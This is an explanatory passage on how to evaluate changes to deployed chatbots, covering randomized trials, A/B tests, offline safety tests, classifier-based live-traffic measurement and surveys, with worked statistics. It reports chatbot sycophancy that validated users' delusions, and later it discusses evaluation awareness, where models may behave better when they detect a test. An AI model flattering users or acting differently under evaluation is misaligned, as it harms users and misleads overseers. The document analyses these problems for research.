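# Randomized trials as an evidence standard for changes to deployed model behavior

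## What it takes to show that a change to a chatbot helped its users

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) assigns people to conditions by chance and compares outcomes that the researchers chose in advance. Medicine relies on RCTs to decide whether a drug or therapy works. Companies that run AI chatbots face a similar question whenever they alter a product that people already use. They may retrain the model, rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's message), route some messages to a different model, or add a feature such as a reminder to take a break. Any such alteration to how a deployed model responds is a behavior change, and companies often claim when announcing one that users will be better off.

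To say that a change to a chatbot helped its users is to make a claim about people, such as that they have fewer symptoms or make better decisions, but the evidence often concerns only the text the model produces. Suppose a company makes its chatbot less affirming when users describe personal troubles. When a woman writes that she has quarreled with her sister, the old version assures her that she did nothing wrong, and the new one asks how the sister saw it. The company has good reason to want this update. OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users whether or not they deserve it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. But to show that its users now handle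 conflicts better, the company would need evidence about what those users do, not only about how the chatbot replies.

### From the update to the user

For an update to help a user, it has to change the model's answers, and the changed answers have to appear in real conversations, where the user writes half the text and may leave out awkward details. The conversation then has to affect what she does afterwards, such as phoning her sister to apologize. The call also has to leave her better off, which it may not if she was the one wronged.

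| Link in the chain | In the example | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Fewer replies endorse the user's side | Offline evaluation: scoring answers to prepared or simulated conversations |
| The conversation | Users with real quarrels get a second point of view | Live-traffic measurement: scoring a sample of real conversations, usually with an automated classifier |
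| What the person does | She calls her sister, or stops using the chatbot | A/B tests for actions inside the product; surveys and trials for actions outside it |
| The user outcome | The two are on good terms again; she feels less distress | Trials that follow people up |

An effect can be lost at any of these links, and Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they liked, mostly web search. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants talked to the models, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the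 model. The final answers of participants who used a chatbot included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant information. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, a third of which were right, and participants' choices among them were right only slightly more often. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these results. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of the real participants. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would surely do better on their own, but the 2024 models were already nearly perfect on their own,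 and the loss occurred when people used them.

A conversation that seems to go well can also fail to change what a user does afterward. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) had chatbots talk with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. A sizable minority of the users reflected on their conduct, and some expressed a willingness to change. But the conversations produced no detectable change in later behavior compared with a control group, and whether a user's conversation was reflective or hostile did not meaningfully predict what they did next. The best experiments on sycophancy ask people what they intend to do about a conflict but don't track what they do, so they leave open whether the less affirming chatbot changes behavior.

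### Potential outcomes and random assignment

The outcome, Y, might be a score from 1 to 7 for how well a user is getting on with the other person a month after the quarrel. Every user has two potential outcomes: Y(1), her score if she talks to the updated chatbot, and Y(0), her score if she talks to the old one. The effect of the update on her is Y(1) − Y(0). She lives through that month only once, so one of the two scores stays unknown. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). He also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "The update helps" has no definite meaning until we specify the alternative, which could be the old version, a talk with a friend, or no chatbot at all.

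The statistical way out is to give up on the individual and ask about the average. With E for the mean over all users, the average treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The average effect of the change is users' average outcome with the new chatbot minus their average outcome with the old one. Different people can supply the information for each average, so a researcher can give one group the new chatbot, leave another on the old one, and subtract the second group's average from the first's.

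The catch is who ends up in which group. Suppose the company offers the less affirming style as an optional setting, and the people who switch it on are those already inclined to make up. With invented numbers: under the old version they would have scored 5.5 on average and everyone else 4.5, and the new version adds 0.5 for anybody who uses it. The company then compares 6.0 with 4.5 and reports a gain of 1.5, three times the true effect. Holland's algebra puts this in general form. If the effect is the same for everyone, then

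observed difference = true effect + (E[Y(0)] among those who got the update − E[Y(0)] among those who did not).

The term in brackets is the gap that would exist without any update. Epidemiologists call this confounding. Something other than the treatment, here a readiness to apologize, differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Confounding can even reverse the sign of the apparent effect. In an invented example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death, but people who take it die 1.5 times as often as those who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients at high risk.

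Random assignment removes the bracket. A coin toss is unrelated to anything about the user, including her two potential outcomes, so users who get the update and users who do not would have had the same average score without it, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The researcher does not need to measure readiness to apologize, or even to have thought of it. But the assignment must actually be random. Upworthy, a US media site, ran tens of thousands of randomized headline tests, and Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that a caching fault had probably kept the site from assigning headlines at random for about half a year. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive.

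An average effect can also hide large differences between users. *Causal Inference* has a table of 20 Greek gods and their relatives in which a heart transplant kills six, saves six and makes no difference to the other eight, so its average effect is zero. A less affirming chatbot might similarly help a user who started a quarrel and hurt one whose sister has bullied her for years. A trial can estimate average effects for subgroups like these if the researchers collect the information needed to tell them apart.

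The notation rests on two further assumptions. The first is that a user's outcome depends only on her own version of the chatbot, which fails if both sisters use it. The second is that "less affirming" describes a single treatment. Curt contradiction and a gentle question about the other person are different treatments, and a trial of one is weak evidence about the other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. If that omission causes the harm, an update that only removes praise may not help.

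### Reading a result

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one the company would need. They randomly assigned 800 people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, and had each person recall a real conflict and discuss it with the chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated their willingness to repair the relationship on a scale of 1 to 7. Those who used the non-sycophantic version scored 0.49 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75).

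A confidence interval is a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. A method that produces 95% intervals will contain the true value in about 95 of 100 studies. This interval excludes zero. By contrast, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial with a less certain result. Clinicians worked with or without AI assistance, and the outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. After adjustment, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The data are compatible with both a 45% reduction in the odds and an 8% increase, so they do not show that the tool helps or that it makes no difference.

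An effect size, d, expresses a difference such as 0.49 points in units that can be compared across scales. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. Assuming two groups of equal size, the width of Cheng and colleagues' interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 and a d of about 0.26. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

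Willingness to make amends is a surrogate outcome, a quick or cheap measure that stands in for the one that matters. User ratings of answer quality are another surrogate, easy for any chatbot company to collect, but they can be misleading rather than just imprecise. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, even though the same experiments showed that those replies made participants less willing to make amends. A company that used such ratings to judge an update that reduced sycophancy would conclude that the update had made the product worse.

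Preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's planned outcomes and analysis, made before anyone sees the data. It guards against presenting a chance result as an effect. If a survey about the quarrel has twenty unrelated questions, on average one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level even if the update does nothing, and the company could report only that one. A preregistered study may still depart from its plan if readers can see where. Bean and colleagues changed their rule for ending data collection after technical faults, added the tests of the models alone after registering, and disclosed both changes in the paper.

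A study has internal validity to the degree that the treatment caused the difference it found, and external validity to the degree that the finding would hold for other people and settings. Cheng and colleagues assigned participants at random, which gives their study a strong claim to internal validity. Its external validity is more doubtful, because the participants were US adults with an average age of 38 who had one conversation about a fairly low-stakes conflict that they had recalled on request. The finding may not hold for somebody who confides in a chatbot every night for months. The AI models being tested also go out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time companies had released much stronger models.

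### How many people a trial needs

A study's power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a comparison of two means, the number of people needed in each group is then

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

The 1.96 is the cutoff, in standard errors, for significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises power from 50% to 80%. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, proposed the formula for statisticians to memorize. For 90% power, the 16 becomes 21.

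Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes 400 people per group, and detecting d = 0.05 takes 6,400, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Cheng and colleagues' 800 participants were comfortably enough to detect a d of 0.26, which takes about 240 per group. But their two chatbots were built to differ sharply, and a real update would probably change the model less. People would also have other conversations and experiences before a researcher asked about their sister a month later. An effect of 0.05 on an outcome like that is quite believable and might be worth having across millions of users, but few academic studies are large enough to detect it.

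Changes in rare outcomes are even harder to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the same rule applies with the squared standard deviation replaced by the variance p(1 − p), where p is the average rate in the two groups. About 2% of patients in the Kenyan trial had a treatment failure. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a quarter of all failures, a trial would need roughly 11,000 patients per group. The Kenyan trial had about 4,700, and because it randomized clinicians and patients of the same clinician tend to be similar, each patient added somewhat less information than an independently randomized patient would have.

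### A/B tests are randomized too

In an A/B test, a technology company randomly assigns its users to two versions of a product and compares the versions on measures that the product records. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were each running more than 20,000 such experiments a year, commonly with over a million users in each experiment. With half a million people per group, the 16/d² rule gives a detectable effect of about 0.006 standard deviations. A well-run A/B test has no less internal validity than a clinical trial.

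The largest difference is in the outcome measured. Kohavi and colleagues describe systems that compute more than a thousand metrics per experiment, such as clicks, revenue and crashes, with a few chosen in advance to decide whether the change ships. They consider sessions per user a particularly good metric, since people who come back more often are usually finding the product useful. That is sensible for a search engine, but for the chatbot it would favor the wrong version, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the sycophantic one. A company could still randomize the update and measure a better outcome by asking users a month later how things stood with the other person, though it would have to contact them and many would not reply.

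A final A/B result is usually based on one or two weeks of data, whereas many medical questions need much longer follow-up. Consent practices also differ. Bean and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee and informed consent from every participant. *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research* says that most people do not notice the experiments that large technology companies run on them.

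Reporting may matter most to people outside the company. The Kenyan trial is listed in a public registry, and its null result was published. Companies publish a few of their surprising A/B results and keep most of the others internal. Yet at the companies where Kohavi and colleagues worked, about two-thirds of the promising ideas tested failed to improve their target metrics. A reader who learns only that a company "A/B tested" its less affirming chatbot does not know which metric the company used to make its decision, or how many earlier versions failed on it.

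## Scoring the model's answers, before release and in live traffic

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would respond better to people in distress. Later that month, the company published results from automated tests, clinicians' comparisons of answers, and real conversations. All of these results concern the model's answers. Companies tend to examine answers first because they can do so without contacting anyone.

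### How to build a test of sensitive conversations

An offline evaluation starts with a definition of a good answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes "taxonomies", detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and the answers the company does and does not want. If a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the desired answer takes his fear seriously without agreeing about the aircraft. For emotional reliance, the taxonomy has to separate ordinary friendly use from an attachment that crowds out a person's relationships or obligations. Outside clinicians reviewed these definitions. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses finer categories, combining seven kinds of harm, such as gaslighting and encouraging dependency, with four chatbot roles to give 28 behaviors to test for. The roles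 depend on who started the harmful exchange and how directly the chatbot takes part.

A random sample of real conversations would contain very few crises, so developers pick hard cases for their tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around cases in which existing models did not yet give ideal answers, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

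Picking cases this way makes a test sensitive to progress but also exaggerates it. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, that model would score 0% and the other about 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August version of GPT-5 scored 27% and 51% on the two new tests rather than zero. Still, some of the gain on any test of this kind probably comes from how the developer chose the prompts.

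Distress often develops over many messages, and a fixed script can't adapt to the chatbot's replies, so some developers have a second model play the user. Lee and colleagues simulate clients using 58 profiles, each with its own core beliefs and emotional patterns, and each client talks to the chatbot for up to ten turns. If the chatbot does no harm, the program rewrites the client's approach to target the chatbot's weak points more directly, up to five times. Across eight models, this search produced a clinically significant failure in 91% to 99.7% of attempts. These rates measure how often a persistent adversary succeeds, so real clients would get harmful replies far less often. One small model, GPT-4o mini, played the client, rewrote the attacks and judged the results, so any quirk in how it assesses harm could affect all three steps.

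OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also mentions new evaluations that simulate extended conversations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on mental health benchmarks with adversarial simulated users. The developer must also choose which settings to test. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it runs its mental health evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because those account for most usage.

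Clinicians or another model then grade the answers. In OpenAI's October update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would agree by luck. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

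If two clinicians agree on 74% of answers and each rejects half of them, κ is 0.48. If each rejects only a fifth, κ falls to 0.19, because two people who each rejected a fifth of answers at random would agree 68% of the time. A grading model can mark thousands of answers cheaply and apply the same instructions every time. But the developer has to check its marks against those of clinicians, and there is no settled verdict to use where clinicians disagree.

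### One update, measured three ways

OpenAI reported the following results for the October update. Each automated test used more than 1,000 challenging conversations.

| Area | Automated test: answers that comply with the taxonomy | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers | Live traffic: estimated fall in noncompliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 responses) | 65% |
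| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 responses) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 responses) | 80% |
| Earlier model in the comparison | GPT-5, August 15 version | GPT-4o | GPT-5, August 15 version |

The gap between the two columns is larger when both are expressed as percentage reductions. On the automated tests, noncompliant answers fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians found reductions of 39% to 52%. However, the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5, from August, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the clinicians were stricter than the grading model. If the August GPT-5 handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o had, part of the October gain only reversed that decline. Alternatively, the grading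 model may have been too lenient. Readers can't tell these explanations apart because the announcement doesn't include a clinicians' comparison with the August version.

The company also used its taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. A jump from 27% to 92% is therefore good evidence that training produced the behavior the taxonomy describes, but much weaker evidence that this is the right behavior.

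The live-traffic estimates reflect actual use more closely, because they come from conversations with real people. But they compare two periods, and the company made other changes in between. It rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the fall in bad answers about suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards" as well as the new model. It also gives no starting rates, so a fall of 65% could mean that the share of bad answers went from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

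Nobody recorded user outcomes, such as whether a person with suicidal thoughts called a helpline, told a friend or felt better the next week. These figures could even improve while users did worse. For example, if people who dislike being sent to a helpline learn to stop mentioning suicide, the model will face fewer of the conversations it handles badly, and those users will have one fewer place to talk.

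In May 2026 OpenAI reported on a later change, for risks that no single message reveals. A user might write on Monday that he wants to die and ask on Thursday, in a new chat, an ordinary-looking question about medicines. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and only for a limited time. In tests designed to imitate high-risk situations within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively.

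Here too the starting levels are missing, so an improvement of 50% could be a rise from 20% safe answers to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The company also had the notes scored, and over more than 4,000 evaluations they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score deserves more attention than it got, because a false note about someone's intentions could affect how the model treats that person in later chats, and an average doesn't show how many notes were badly wrong. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes, which is the closest thing to evidence from users.

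### Finding rare conversations in live traffic

A company has to find its real conversations about suicide before it can score them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At rates this low, even an accurate classifier's flags are mostly false positives.

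Suppose that 0.15% of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and that the classifier correctly flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 99% of the other users (its specificity).

| | Show signs | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or 12%. In general, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of correct flags is

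sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

When p is tiny, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outnumber everything else. These accuracy figures are illustrative, but OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty in a footnote, saying that it has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

Counting is affected as well. The classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true 0.15%. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, with the formula

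estimated prevalence = (share flagged + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the true specificity is 98.9% and the analyst assumes 99%, the formula gives 0.26% instead of 0.15%, so the estimate is about three-quarters too high.

False alarms also distort the measured effect of an update. Suppose that bad answers in the sensitive conversations fall from 20% to 7%, a drop of 65%, and that 1% of answers in the falsely flagged conversations are bad both before and after. Averaged over everything the classifier flags, the drop is only 47%. Missed conversations may instead make the improvement look larger than it is. Both the classifier and the chatbot may miss a user's hint at suicide in private slang, especially if the developer built both around the same taxonomy, and the failure is then not counted. Without knowing the classifier's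 accuracy, an outsider cannot tell which error is larger in a figure like OpenAI's 65%.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Clinicians can put limits on these errors by reading conversations that no classifier selected. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations* for Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash has two safeguards. The conversational model can refer a user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier monitors the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources.

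The researchers sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, from users who had agreed to share data for research. A judge model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed, and confirmed 80 cases. In 77 of them, the conversational model had given crisis resources anyway. In the other three, which involved self-harm without suicidal intent, it had given none.

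The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Many of those 800 conversations were false alarms. Of the 276 September conversations that clinicians reviewed, 231 showed no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the failure rate was 3.8%.

To check the judge, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing its verdicts. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its flags were right even though its specificity was 99.2%. That 55% is much higher than the 12% in the worked example, mainly because about 1% of Ash's conversations involve these risks, several times the rate in the example.

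Ash had given crisis resources in all six cases. When no failures occur in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so Stamatis and colleagues put failures at no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 conversations involved someone at risk, and zero failures in six is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39% in such conversations. To get a tighter limit, clinicians would have to read many thousands of random conversations, almost all of them uneventful.

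The researchers also ran Ash and six general-purpose models through four published test sets. Two were no longer informative because every model gave acceptable answers nearly all the time. On the third, which contains prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash produced harmful content in 6.2% of answers and the other models in 18% to 52%. The fourth measured how directly a model answers 30 questions about suicide. Ash seldom answered directly, even when clinicians rated the question as very low risk. The researchers accept that this could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance, and that directness does not in itself measure safety.

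These tests used the models without banners or other product safeguards and mostly examined different behavior from the audit, so neither set of results can validate the other. The audit captured language that a test author would be unlikely to invent. One user had created a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors for how close the user was to acting. The classifier missed later messages in this code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. The audit's data do not include whether anyone called the crisis number.

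### When a safe answer is the wrong one

All of these scores assume a definition of good behavior. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, dispute the usual one. Their main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient recounts the memory in detail and stays with the distress until she learns she can bear it. A therapist who interrupts to soothe her reinforces the avoidance the treatment is meant to end. Yet many taxonomies reward soothing. In OpenAI's example of a strengthened answer, the model asks the man who fears the aircraft to name five things he can see and to breathe slowly.

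Suhas BN and colleagues gave four models 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions and had three other models judge the replies. In one of these moments, a patient is reliving a car crash. The reference reply asks her to rate her distress. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 told her that she was safe and should focus on her breathing, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite added a suggestion to contact emergency services or a crisis line if she could not keep herself safe. Gemini treated a remembered event as a present emergency in 49 cases. Three of the four models scored almost perfectly throughout for acknowledging distress, so a test of warmth alone would have missed the problem.

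The study shows fairly convincingly that the default replies of current models can break the rules of this therapy. Its title claims more, but the researchers cannot say that safety training caused the replies, because they did not compare models with and without it, or that the replies did harm, because no patients took part. The judges often disagreed about whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate (κ was 0.27), and their average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.90. The largest declines, at the highest level of risk, are based on six scenes, and the paper gives Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 an appropriateness score on those scenes of 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another.

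In a second experiment, the researchers took ordinary exercises in which patients learn to challenge unhelpful thoughts and added lines such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself." Qwen and Gemini, which had done badly in the exposure scenes, carried on almost unaffected. Sonnet, which had done best there, inserted safety remarks in 31% of cases, and the researchers counted these as interference. Many therapists would surely want somebody to respond to the line about self-harm. The paper's most useful result is that the same reply can comply with one taxonomy and violate another. Grading more replies will not settle which taxonomy is right, because that depends on what happens to patients.

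### Whether good scores carry over to people

A few studies have compared offline scores with results from people. In the *Nature Medicine* study described earlier, Bean and colleagues checked whether common kinds of test would have predicted how poorly participants did with the chatbots. They picked 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, while participants using it were right less than 20% of the time.

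Simulated patients did little better as predictors, even on the simpler task of choosing what kind of care to seek. They chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the human participants. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. A company that tunes a chatbot on users like these may be fitting it to a narrower range of behavior than real patients show.

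That study compared chatbots with other sources of help. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared versions of one product, which is closer to the problem a company faces with an update. The original version was a rule-based diet chatbot that commented on users' food diaries. One new version used a language model to rephrase its stock messages, and another added counseling from a model that the researchers had trained on supportive replies annotated by experts. In an offline test with 20 crowd workers, about 65% of the workers' responses favored the rephrased messages and 72% judged them more natural. For counseling, the researchers chose the model that did best overall on automatic text scores and on their own reading of its output.

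They then randomly assigned participants to the three versions for seven weeks, and 81 people completed the trial. The new features brought no consistent improvement in diet, mood or use of the chatbot. Of the paper's 33 comparisons between pairs of groups, two were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. People who had the counseling feature used the chatbot on more days, but the chatbot also prompted them every Friday to try the feature. Rephrasing, which was supposed to make the chatbot more engaging, had no detectable effect on engagement.

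The trial had only about 27 people per group. By the 16/d² rule, that gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.77 standard deviations or larger, which would be large for a change in wording. The new features may therefore have helped a little without the trial detecting it. The language model was also small by current standards, and users complained that its advice was generic. Still, Li and colleagues show that good offline ratings did not guarantee an effect large enough for a trial like theirs to detect.

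Offline tests can misrepresent the answers users receive, because they usually put each question to a model with no memory of the user. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers compared these with answers from the same models through an API. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, 93% of the offline answers included Tesla, compared with 35% of the answers from users' accounts. For one medical exam question, the answers from users' accounts included all four options.

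Memory and personalization are plausible causes, but a chat product may also differ from the bare model in its system prompt and other settings, and the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference. None of the prompts concerned mental health, and the models (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are old. The result still matters for sensitive conversations, because a person who confides in a chatbot every night accumulates far more history than a test prompt contains. Wang and colleagues also simulated users offline by giving the model invented user profiles. Its recommendations tended to vary even more than those in real accounts, but on the medical exam questions, answers varied more in the real accounts than in any of the simulations. Invented profiles are an easy way to make offline tests more varied, but developers would still have to check that the answers varied in the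 right ways.

Together, these studies are good evidence that an offline score cannot substitute for results with people. They don't show how often an update that raises the score also helps users. To answer that, researchers would need both an offline score and a user outcome for many updates, and the diet trial provides them for only two.

Newer models may also recognize that a conversation is a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning turns to how somebody will grade or reward its answer. The company also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it treats users. It is unclear how much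 this affects tests of sensitive conversations, but a simulated client whose distress escalates on cue for ten turns may be fairly easy to spot. Live traffic has an advantage here because the conversations are real.

### What offline tests do well

Offline tests remain the only practical way to examine some failures. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so a trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 such people a week. The company's automated test has more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a developer can run it before release, when no user will see a dangerous answer. No ethics committee would let researchers expose suicidal people to a model that might give them instructions in order to measure how often it does.

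A developer can also repeat a test exactly, including on models that are no longer in use. OpenAI ran its new tests on the August version of GPT-5, which produced the starting scores of 27% and 50%. Side effects show up just as quickly. On a quiz of short factual questions, the October model's accuracy was 44%, down from 46%, and its hallucination rate was 52%, up from 49%. These changes are small, but a trial of distressed users would probably never have revealed them.

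Bad scores are also easier to act on than good ones. If a model gives a simulated teenager instructions for self-harm, the developer can fix the model or hold back the release without waiting for evidence from people. A good score covers only the failures that somebody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI's offline tests missed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that the company had to withdraw.

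## Case reports, surveys and before-and-after studies of users

Users noticed sycophancy in an updated GPT-4o that OpenAI's tests had missed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many complained the model flattered them so much that they could not use it. Like case reports, surveys and studies that follow users over time, these complaints are evidence about people rather than about the model's answers. But all of these sources lack random assignment to a version of the chatbot, so any comparison may include a difference that would exist anyway.

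### Reports of harm

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed 185 accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and friends wrote the other 90. Pairs of clinically experienced raters coded each account and found descriptions consistent with delusions, most often grandiose, in 102 accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a death by suicide.

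These percentages don't estimate how common such harms are. The 55% is the share with delusions among people who reported a harm, and nobody knows how many users had similar conversations without being harmed. The figures also depend on who wrote the account. Loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common in accounts by relatives and friends than in users' own, as one would expect, since people who have lost insight can hardly report it. Raters also often disagreed about whether an account described a delusion (κ was 0.52).

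The accounts also don't establish cause, because each one describes what happened to a person who used a chatbot, not what would have happened otherwise. About a third of the people already had a psychiatric diagnosis. In the 86 accounts that date the harm, it began mostly between April and September 2025. The sycophantic GPT-4o is one possible explanation, but Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT also gained memory across chats that April, and that the cluster may simply reflect growing use. The form also opened in August 2025, when people would have easily remembered harms from that spring and summer. The researchers call their findings "preliminary signal detection".

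Detecting signals is still valuable, because researchers can't design a trial to test for a harm nobody has thought of. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who has received messages from worried users and relatives since 2023, proposes three tracks of research. The first is for clinicians to publish case reports. A single case can be good evidence of cause if the symptoms stop when the exposure stops and return when it resumes. Few reports about chatbots are that clear. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

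Østergaard's group also searched systematically for cases in the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients with mental illness, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to PsyPost, the search found notes on chatbot use for 126 patients, and the researchers identified potentially harmful consequences in 38, including worsened delusions in 11. Although this search has a denominator, 38 in 54,000 is not a rate of harm, because a case is recorded only if a doctor learns about the chatbot use and thinks it worth writing down. Such notes became more frequent over time, which could reflect more harm, more chatbot use, or more doctors who had read about the problem.

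### Surveys and the lonely user

Surveys include people who have no harm to report. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which 10 is the usual threshold for referral to treatment. About a tenth of the sample used AI at least daily, and these people had 1.29 times the odds of scoring 10 or more (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

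The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the country. After adjustment, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Both differences are small, about 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations. Also adjusting for social media use barely changed the results.

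Adjustment can only deal with characteristics that the researchers measured and put into the model, and loneliness was not among them. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on mood at all, but that lonely people are twice as likely to use them daily. With invented numbers for 1,000 adults:

| | Adults | Use a chatbot daily | Do not | Average PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 300 | 60 | 240 | 10 |
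| Not lonely | 700 | 70 | 630 | 5 |

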